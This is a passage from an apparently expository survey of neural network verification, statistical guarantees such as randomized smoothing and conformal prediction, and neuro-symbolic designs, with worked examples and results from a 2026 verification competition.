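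On selected small attention blocks, the method took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per image, while branch and bound took 268 to 395 seconds. These times don't apply to complete blocks, where computing other bounds takes most of the time. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter limit from the ranges of the scores alone. To improve on it, a verifier would have to account for how the scores depend on one another. Their experiments all used a single block, whereas large language models have dozens.

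More hardware is another possible solution. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two GPUs and obtained exactly the same bounds as with one. When they verified wide networks without case splitting, this reduced peak memory on each GPU by 34 to 39 percent. It saved no memory on one of the competition's small transformers, whose 75,000 weights take up only 0.3 of the 1,020 megabytes that the computation used on each GPU. They also proved a property of one of the competition's 100-class photo classifiers, again without saving memory. They did not report running times.

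### Language models

The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to a realistic use of verification with language models. One is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns the sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, decides from these numbers alone. The designers collected rewordings of each question and drew the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of the rewordings. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

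A proof of this kind does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof guarantees nothing. But many points inside the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 refutations may be harmless. The approach could still be useful for a filter in front of a larger model, as its designers intend.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating a language model into a simpler kind of machine that existing tools can analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and reads a text one symbol at a time. Each step from one state to another has a number. Multiplying the numbers along each path through the states, then adding the products, gives the automaton's output for a text.

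To build the automaton, one chooses a maximum length and makes a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that combination. If a standard matrix calculation shows that the table has a simple enough structure, a small automaton reproduces the table exactly. Otherwise the automaton approximates the table, and the error depends on how much of the table's structure it leaves out.

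With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, the table has about 10²⁰ entries, because there are about 10¹⁰ beginnings of at most two symbols and as many endings. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table's size has kept them from trying the method on real transformers, so there is no verified model or running time to report. Their theory also covers only a single attention layer.

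The developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, have begun work on larger language models under the name ZonoGPT. But the proofs described here all concern classifiers, which process an input once and output one of a fixed list of answers. A chatbot generates a word, adds it to the text and runs again, often thousands of times, so a verifier would have to account for every text that could arise. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that research on models of that size mostly uses statistical guarantees, tests and monitoring instead.

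### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, for a total of 1,135 such answers. Agate, a new verifier, gave 955 of them, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and α,β-CROWN one.

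False proofs are more dangerous than invalid counterexamples, but the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. Otherwise they accept the answer. SobolBox, for instance, mainly samples a network's inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organisers credited 204 of them.

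ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the small transformers, while no other verifier proved more than 123. This might be a real advance, but ACT proved far fewer properties than α,β-CROWN on the 100-class photo classifiers and gave wrong answers on two other sets. A false proof about the transformers would probably go unnoticed, because the designers of that set removed the images for which they could find adversarial examples. They warn that the set may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

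Two other sets were designed to catch such errors. One uses the connection between networks and logic puzzles that makes verification NP-complete. Edoardo Manino generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, with up to 100 variables, and turned them into ReLU networks, so the right answer for each network is known. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong and CORA got one wrong.

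The other set, SoundnessBench, contains networks with counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. It would expose a verifier that reports a proof whenever it fails to find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 14 of the 60 properties. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this set, which its own developers had proposed. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

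These tests can reveal bugs, but passing them doesn't show that a verifier is sound. The networks in both sets use only simple, common operations, so they wouldn't reveal a mistake in how a verifier handles attention, for example.

Rounding causes errors even in a program without bugs. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because there are not enough digits to store 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can add numbers in different orders, so they can disagree about whether a borderline input violates a property.

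Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that violated the limits slightly, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could earn points. In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to be exactly within its limits. If the output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points, but it doesn't count against a verifier that claims a proof.

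This rule still allows contradictory answers. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, from a smaller part of the competition, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN must have "proved" at least one property that they refuted. None of the three lost points, presumably because the output was within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds its results, so it can't settle such close cases.

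Some developers try to account for rounding in the verifier itself. PyRAT's developers say its bounds remain sound under rounding on a CPU, though they entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved their method sound for exact arithmetic but used rounded arithmetic in most of their experiments.

A more general solution is for the verifier to produce a certificate, which a second, much simpler program can check. For the branch-and-bound proof about the network with two hidden neurons, the certificate would list the cases and the short calculation that settles each one. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each calculation is right. It doesn't have to search for anything, so it can be simple enough for people to verify with a proof assistant.

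The main disadvantage of certificates is their length. A certificate needs an entry for every case the verifier had to check, and Reluplex needed more than half a million splits for one ACAS Xu property. To cover rounding, the calculations also have to describe the arithmetic of the computer that will run the network. Ladner and colleagues describe certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition.

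## Can statistical guarantees take the place of proofs?

A developer who can't prove a property of a large network can still run the network many times and count its failures. The count gives a statistical guarantee, a bound on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the network's size, so developers can get such guarantees for networks that no verifier can handle.

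### Counting failures

If a network fails on a random input with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the runs fails, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. For large n, that value is close to 3/n, so 10,000 runs without a failure bound the failure rate at 0.0003. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise the bound to 0.00047.

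Showing that a failure rate is very low takes very long tests. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance that limits some failures to one per billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. A simulator can run many hours in parallel, but the resulting bound on the failure rate then applies only to the situations that the simulator generates.

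Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra runs. At 99.9999 percent confidence the bound is 13.8/n, so cutting the chance of a misleading sample from one in 20 to one in a million requires less than five times as many runs for the same bound.

Whether a bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate is good enough depends on the use. A service with ten million requests a day could meet it and still fail on 3,000 of them. The bound also assumes that the requests resemble the test inputs, and an attacker can choose requests that don't.

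### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random samples in a way that does cover an attacker's choices, within limits. It turns an image classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can alter the picture without changing this answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the most frequent class with probability at least pA, and any other class with probability at most pB, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

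> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normally distributed number has a 99 percent chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16.

The length of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A length of 1 is enough to change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. An attacker who spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels moves each value by less than one step.

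The theorem works because altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the network's answers on one limit its possible answers on the other. In the worst case, the network gives a different answer everywhere beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the picture straight towards this boundary, the network still assigns 63 percent of the noisy copies to the original class after a distance of 1, and 50 percent after 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone.

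The network's size and design don't appear in the formula. But nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which left at most a 0.1 percent chance of reporting too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per image for a 50-layer network that classifies ImageNet photos. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier was provably right, apart from that 0.1 percent chance of error, for 49 percent of the photos, and its ordinary accuracy was 67 percent. At a radius of 3, it was provably right for 12 percent, and its ordinary accuracy was 44 percent.

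The certified radius grows slowly with the number of copies sampled. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise it to only 4.3σ.

The noise in smoothing comes from the developer's own random number generator, unlike the test inputs in plain sampling. The guarantee holds for any change the attacker picks within the radius. In this respect smoothing is much closer to a proof of local robustness than to a test. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy that classifier and run the network many times for every answer. An attacker can also try to make the vote so close that the classifier declines to answer.

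*LipNeXt* (2026) develops a deterministic alternative for networks with up to billions of weights. It argues that even a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and it objects to the thousands of runs needed per image. The objection about false certificates seems weaker to me than the one about runs, because when all the runs agree, doubling their number cuts the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million for the same radius.

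*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to two language models used as classifiers. Each has 8 billion weights, almost 60 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. At a radius of 0.05, three of the four certified accuracies were no better than random guessing. After the researchers trained the models on noisy data, all four rose to between 68 and 100 percent.

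In that case, the noise was added to features of network traffic. Ordinary text is harder because adding a little Gaussian noise to a word doesn't produce another word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that certification for text therefore needs a different formulation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction allows for the network's mistakes by replacing its single answer with a list of possible answers. The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability that the user chooses. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a recipe that works with any classifier.

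Suppose a network assigns probabilities to different animals, and we have nine labelled photos that it didn't see in training. Each photo's score is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right animal. In order, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95. For 80 percent coverage, we multiply 0.8 by the number of photos plus one, which gives 8, and take the eighth score, 0.70. For each new photo, we list every animal with a probability of at least 0.30. If the network gives 0.55 to cat, 0.35 to dog and 0.10 to fox, the list is "cat, dog". If it gives 0.95 to cat, the list is just "cat".

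The new photo also has a score, although we can't calculate it without knowing the right answer. If all ten photos come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80 percent chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the right animal is on the list. The 80 percent chance holds for any network, but a useless one would produce lists too long to help anyone.

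The guarantee is an average over all inputs. Suppose a system has 90 percent coverage, and a tenth of its photos are taken at night. It could cover 95 percent of the daytime photos and only 45 percent of the night ones.

The guarantee also depends on whether the new inputs and the network's behaviour match the calibration data. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight language models with 12 combinations of settings, such as the precision of the stored weights and the randomness of the output. They found that changing these settings after calibration could make coverage substantially lower than measured, even when the questions and the trained model stayed the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that an attacker can also break the guarantee by exploiting a model's tendency to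 go along with others' opinions.

### RoMA and gRoMA

Plain sampling needs so many runs because it learns little from a run that succeeds. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) also measures how close each run came to failing. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, set out the method as follows:

1. Make many random copies of an input, each altered by no more than a fixed amount.
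2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and test again.
4. If the scores pass, use their mean and standard deviation to calculate how often a random copy would exceed a chosen confidence threshold.

In an example from Levy and Katz, the scores for 10,000 copies of one image had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4.3 percent of random copies should exceed it (Levy and Katz give 4.1 percent).

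For a failure rate this high, counting failures would be enough. The method needs fewer samples than counting when the threshold is so high that no sampled copy reaches it, but its estimate then depends entirely on the assumed curve. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event is about six standard deviations above the mean, while a thousand samples typically reach only a little beyond three. The normality test can't check the shape of the curve where there are no samples. Levy and Katz found that the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13 percent of their 10,000 test images before rescaling. With rescaling, the method gave a result for 82 to 90 percent of the images, depending on the experiment.

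Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact method that divides up the whole input region and measures the share that fails. On six small networks where the exact method finished, the results agreed well, differing by at most one percentage point. But the true failure rates were between 10 and 95 percent, so this is weak evidence about rare failures. For one network, RoMA estimated a failure rate of 9.6 percent when the true rate was 10.6 percent. An error of that size would be far too large for checking a target of one failure in a billion.

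For five of the collision avoidance networks, the exact method hadn't finished after 24 hours, while RoMA took at most about 15 minutes. RoMA estimated that property 2, which Reluplex had refuted for 35 of 36 networks, held for 97 to 99 percent of the inputs. This estimate is useful because a single counterexample doesn't show how often a property holds, but there was no exact figure to check it against.

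Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of a language model with 110 million weights that classifies reviews as positive or not. When they simulated typing errors, the scores weren't normally distributed even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact rates, which the researchers could calculate by trying every possible one-character error.

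gRoMA extends the method from one input to a whole category. It draws a sample of inputs from the category, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. A general formula called Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far this average is likely to be from the true one. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, used 100 images for each of ten categories and got robustness scores from 99.52 to 99.91 percent. But they allowed an error of 5 percentage points, which is at least ten times as large as the failure rates they measured. Even this margin required them to assume that scores stay within five standard deviations of their mean. If a score can be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, Hoeffding's inequality allows up to a 61 percent chance that the average of 100 images is at least 5 points too high.

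Levy and Perl propose the same procedure for certifying an automatic brake to one failure per billion hours, but they report no measurements. If we again let scores take any value and treat the target as a rate per image, a margin of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing a million images per second would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system, and they make no claim about deliberate attacks.

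### Bounds for a language model's answers

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time because it picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random, according to probabilities the network calculates. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

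The upper bound comes from ordinary sampling. The lower bound is new, and it holds with certainty instead of with 95 percent confidence. It uses the fact that an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a harmful answer begins with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the model produces this beginning with a probability of 0.001. Once the beginning is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the total probability of harm is at least 0.001. The program adds up the probabilities of all the harmful beginnings it finds. Any it misses would only increase the total, so the bound is valid however the program searches.

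To find harmful beginnings quickly, the researchers compare the network's internal values for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. The program then prioritizes likely beginnings whose internal values resemble those of the harmful answers.

They tested four prompts on Microsoft's Phi-4 and the 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2. For three of the prompts, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, which is a crude definition. Each experiment covered several settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens and took about an hour on one high-end GPU.

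The resulting bounds are far apart. The highest lower bound was 1.34 in a million, for a prompt that asked Llama about the best ways to rob a bank. The upper bound in the same case was 10 percent, about 75,000 times as high. For Phi-4, the lower bounds were at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and in some cases zero, while the upper bounds were between 25 and 28 percent.

The upper bounds are loose mainly because the researchers limited each run to 1,000 tokens. The bounds imply that this was enough for only 11 to 95 complete answers, none of which was harmful. More samples would tighten the bounds, but an upper bound of one in a million would require 3.7 million harmless answers to a single prompt.

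The lower bound can show that a model is unsafe for some uses, even when sampling would almost never find the failure, but it can't show that a model is safe. Sending the bank robbery prompt a million times at the same setting would give at least a 74 percent chance of getting a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method from single prompts to distributions of prompts, but this still wouldn't cover attackers who search for the worst prompt.

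### Combining a failure rate with a proof

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, concludes that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but warns that they are hard to use when reasoning about systems that combine AI with traditional software. Most AI systems are of this kind, because they contain ordinary software as well as a neural network.

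For example, suppose engineers have proved that the automatic brake stops the car in time whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, and tests show that the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one camera image in 10,000. The proof assumes that the detector is always right, so it doesn't cover what the software does when the detector is wrong. At ten images per second, a detector with that error rate could make 3.6 mistakes in an hour of images that show pedestrians.

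The engineers could change the software so that it fails only if the detector misses the same pedestrian in five images in a row. If the mistakes were independent, the probability of this would be 10⁻²⁰. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing in one image, it will probably miss them in the next. If a miss in one image always meant a miss in all five, the probability would still be one in 10,000. The measured failure rate for single images is compatible with both figures and everything in between.

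The software also affects which images the network receives. If the car brakes late, the next images show the pedestrian at closer range, and such images may be rare in the test data. The engineers would have to measure the failure rate again for the complete system, and do so again when they change the software. In Hoare's system, by contrast, they could replace one part with another that meets the same specification and keep the rest of the proof.

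### A bound on the real model or a proof about a toy

Despite these problems, a statistical bound on the network people actually use can be more useful than a proof about a much smaller one. A hospital that wants to buy a large model learns nothing about it from a proof about a two-layer transformer. Testing the model on ten thousand cases from the hospital's own records at least gives evidence about how it performs on that hospital's patients.

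Developers who insist on proof may also end up with a worse network. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a form of certified training that often set many of a network's weights to zero. Smoothing a larger, ordinary network gave higher certified accuracy at every radius they compared, although each certificate had a small chance of being wrong.

A developer has to weigh that chance against the chance that a supposed proof is wrong. Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, as the 2026 competition showed, and nobody can reliably estimate how many bugs remain. The random error in a sampling method has a known limit, which the developer can lower by running more samples. Sampling software can have bugs too, but it is usually much simpler than a verifier.

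This argument works best when failures are random and a moderate failure rate is acceptable. It is much weaker when one failure could be catastrophic or when attackers can search for one. Smoothing gives guarantees against attackers, but only for small changes to a given input. For the brake, a proof about a toy detector doesn't apply to the real one, and it isn't feasible to test the real one for long enough to show a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

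## Can symbolic and statistical methods be united in one verifiable system?

The automatic brake discussed above combines a neural network, which engineers can only test, with ordinary software, which they can prove things about. Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI design such combinations on purpose. They want a network to handle the parts of a task that nobody can write rules for, while the rest stays in a form that people can read and prove things about.

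### The case for combining them

André Platzer, a computer scientist in Karlsruhe, calls any such combination "intersymbolic AI". *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) illustrates what each kind of AI is good for with an inference about rain. Suppose that if it is raining, the road is wet, and that the road is not wet. Then it is not raining. Anyone can check this inference without knowing anything about roads, because it depends only on the words "if" and "not". But a network is better than symbolic AI at judging whether a camera image shows a wet road.

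Platzer finds that symbolic and sub-symbolic AI have mostly complementary strengths and weaknesses. Logic is exact, but people have to write down its premises, while neural networks learn from data but are hard to get right. He calls it naive to hope that combining them will add up the strengths and cancel out the weaknesses. A designer has to choose which parts to make symbolic. For a vehicle, one might use logic to understand how it moves, let a network learn to control it, and use logic again to make sure the learned controller is safe.

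The term has since become the theme of a two-day conference track. In *Formal Methods for Intersymbolic AI*, the track's organisers, ter Beek, Dubslaff and Schaefer (2025), list as an open question whether any general method can provide the benefits of both approaches.

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, proposes a cycle with three steps. Developers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about those rules, and build the results back into the network before training it further. Suppose a network has learned from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. If developers can extract the rule that X is taller than Z whenever X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, they can apply it to towers of any height, including ones far taller than those in the training pictures. They can also reuse the rule for a network that compares handwritten numbers. d'Avila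 Garcez expects this to take less data than training ever larger networks.

d'Avila Garcez is also one of the 17 authors behind Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, who argue that combined systems are already common. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and they place existing systems on a scale for each. The scale for assurances starts with networks trained without any stated requirements. Further along are networks whose training or output layer takes the requirements into account, and at the far end are networks that meet a requirement because of how they are built. A network for molecules, for example, can have a structure that guarantees it respects rotations.

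By this account, neuro-symbolic systems include language models that run code and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program that searches for mathematical proofs and uses Lean to check them. This broad definition makes it easy to find successes but hard to tell how much neuro-symbolic research contributed to them. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that industry developed its own combinations of symbolic and statistical methods largely independently of that research, and that their scales are only qualitative.

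How much anyone can prove about a combined system depends on how its designers join the parts.

### Rules in the training loss

Developers can turn a rule into a number that measures how badly the network violates it, and add that number to the ordinary loss. A differentiable logic is a recipe for this translation. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, train networks with

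> total loss = prediction loss + λ × worst violation of the rule near the training example

where λ sets how much the rule counts. As in adversarial training, the program has to search for the worst violation and may miss it.

The word "and" is difficult to translate. Suppose a rule has two requirements, and the network violates one by 2 and the other by 1. If the program uses the larger number, the loss is 2, and backpropagation gets no information about the smaller violation. Flinkow and colleagues instead use a formula that, at its simplest setting, gives log(e² + e¹) = 2.31. Reducing either violation now reduces the loss, and the larger one has about 73 percent of the influence. But repeating a requirement also changes the loss, so two copies of a violation of 2 give 2.69 instead of 2. According to a theorem they cite, some compromise of this kind is unavoidable.

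After training, a verifier checked how often the networks obeyed the rules. For local robustness on handwritten digits, it could prove the rule for 46 percent of cases on average, though this varied a lot between runs. The best competing logic reached about 10 percent, and the baseline reached 0. For a rule against confusing footwear with other clothing, the figure was 97.4 percent.

So this kind of training can make a rule far more likely to hold, but it doesn't guarantee it. The guarantee comes from the verifier, which can only handle networks of limited size.

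### Output layers that rule out forbidden answers

A fixed layer at the end of a neural network can enforce a rule for every input. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which a network estimates which concepts apply to an image and a logic layer derives the answer from those concepts.

Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. The network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If it treats these as independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the layer gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. The combination of a red light and "go" has a probability of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are.

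The proof concerns only the layer, so the network can be any size. Developers can do something similar with a language model by blocking every token that would break a given grammar. A program the model writes this way is certain to have valid syntax, although it may still do the wrong thing.

The layer can require a lot of computation. In principle it has to add up the probabilities of every combination of concepts, and 30 yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations. Designers therefore compile the rule in advance into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which is often much smaller than the full sum. Another design, the semantic loss, needs less computation because it uses the circuit only during training. Marconato and colleagues point out that the network is then no longer guaranteed to follow the rule. Even a network that never violates the rule on its training data may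 violate it on new inputs.

The layer guarantees only that the answer follows from the concepts the network supplies. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the layer will validly derive "go" from incorrect concepts.

### A proved controller that can take over

Engineers can also let a learned controller run a machine while a monitor checks each of the controller's decisions. If a decision could lead to danger, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. This is called a Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes it the final safeguard in a plan for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. The region test for ACAS X follows the same idea.

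For example, suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at 3, and its controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Braking from 20 metres per second takes 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the car accelerates, it will travel about 2 metres before the next decision and reach 20.3 metres per second, and braking from that speed takes 41.2 metres. The monitor therefore allows the learned controller to accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 43.2 metres away. At 42 metres it applies the brakes instead, and the car stops with 2 metres to spare. After every decision the car still has room to stop, so it never hits the obstacle, no matter what the learned controller does.

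Working out the right condition is much harder for more realistic motion. Platzer describes ModelPlex, a technique that derives the monitor from a proof about how the vehicle moves, so the monitor checks exactly what the proof assumes. Justified Speculative Control uses such monitors for controllers that learn by trial and error. VerSAILLE, a related method, does the whole analysis before launch. It has to verify the network itself, so the size of the network matters again.

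Platzer warns that a safety net can also distort what a controller learns. A car that trains with one might learn to always accelerate at full speed, because the net brakes before any impact. The car would then satisfy the proof but drive in a way that passengers wouldn't accept.

The approach also requires a safe action that is always available. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. The monitor needs correct measurements too, and if a camera and a neural network supply the distance to the obstacle, the proof relies on a component that nobody has proved correct.

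Zheng and colleagues want such components to report how uncertain they are, and to output "unknown" outside the conditions they were built for. In the example, if the measured distance could be wrong by up to 3 metres, the monitor could require 46.2 metres instead of 43.2. Someone would still have to show that the error never exceeds 3 metres. Zheng and colleagues suggest using statistical methods such as conformal prediction for this, but then the claim that the whole car is safe would also be statistical.

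### A proof that uses the network's behaviour as a lemma

Engineers can verify one property of the network and use that property in a proof about the whole system, instead of overruling the network. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues do this for a simulated car that has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind.

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The wind's speed changes by at most 1 metre per time step in each step. The network receives the current reading r and the previous reading r′, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues require the following of it:

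> If r and r′ are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then c + 2r − r′ is between −1.25 and 1.25.

The expression 2r − r′ predicts the next reading if the car keeps drifting at the same rate. If the readings are 1 and then 2, the predicted reading is 3, and the network has to output a value between −4.25 and −1.75 to bring the car back towards the centre.

This is enough to keep the car on the road. In each step, the car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the wind's speed, so its next move differs from its last one only by c and the change in the wind. With a perfect sensor and steady wind, the next position would be c + 2r − r′, which is less than 1.25 metres from the centre. The error in r counts twice and the error in r′ once, so together they add at most 0.75 metres. The change in the wind adds at most 1 metre, so the total is less than 3 metres and the car is still on the road. The next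 reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the requirement applies again in the next step, and so on for as long as the car drives.

The work of proving this is divided between people and programs:

1. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda, a proof assistant, to prove that any controller that meets the requirement keeps the car on the road. This proof doesn't mention weights or neurons.
2. They trained a small network with three layers to act as the controller.
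3. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, checks that this particular network meets the requirement.
4. Their program, Vehicle, translates the requirement for Marabou and passes the result back to Agda.

The translation is necessary because the network takes scaled inputs, not readings in metres. Networks learn better from inputs of similar size, so each reading r is scaled to (r + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1 for readings from −4 to 4. In the scaled numbers x₀ and x₁, the requirement is that 16x₀ − 8x₁ + c lies between 2.75 and 5.25 whenever both inputs are between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Vehicle uses Marabou to check whether the expression can be 2.75 or less, and whether it can be 5.25 or more. If neither is possible, the network meets the requirement.

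Few people would recognise those numbers as a rule about staying on the road. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two forms the "embedding gap". Without a tool like Vehicle, someone would have to write the requirement separately for the training program, the verifier and the proof assistant, and hope that all three versions mean the same thing.

Vehicle doesn't pass the network's weights to Agda, because proof assistants can't handle large networks. The largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. In the file that Vehicle writes for Agda, the network is an unknown function, and Agda accepts Vehicle's result that it meets the requirement without checking it. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof fails until Marabou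 has checked the new version.

As with a subroutine in Hoare's system, developers can replace the network with any other that passes the same check, and the proof about the car remains valid.

The result still depends on things that Agda doesn't check. The proof relies on both Vehicle and Marabou, although Daggitt and colleagues have proved that Vehicle translates requirements correctly for the verifier. They would like Marabou to produce certificates that Agda could check. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds the network's results.

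Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy scenario. A real car would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination. The method needs a requirement that someone can write down, which they say makes it hard to apply to images and language. The 0.25-metre limit for the car's sensor is an assumption that the manufacturer of a simple position sensor might be able to justify. But if a network estimated the position from camera images, engineers would have no specification for the network, just as they have none for the pedestrian detector.

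### Verifying a system that reasons with probabilities

For designs with a layer of logic at the end, a verifier can examine the network and the logic together. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, tried this on a driving task. Two networks look at the same dashcam image. One estimates whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front, and the other chooses between accelerating and braking. The rule is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. A small circuit calculates the probability that the networks' outputs obey it:

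> P = (1 − car in front) × (1 − red light) × accelerate + brake

If the networks give 0.8 for a car in front, 0.6 for a red light, 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking, then P = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724. The verifier has to show that P stays above 0.5 for every small change to the image.

Suppose the range of each of the networks' n outputs is already known. The highest and lowest values of P occur where every output is at one end of its range, so in the worst case there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Without a compiled circuit, calculating P for even one combination is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Manginas and colleagues conclude that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions could be checked quickly if counting problems of this kind could be solved instantly.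 Compiling the circuit in advance removes the counting, but not the need to search through the combinations.

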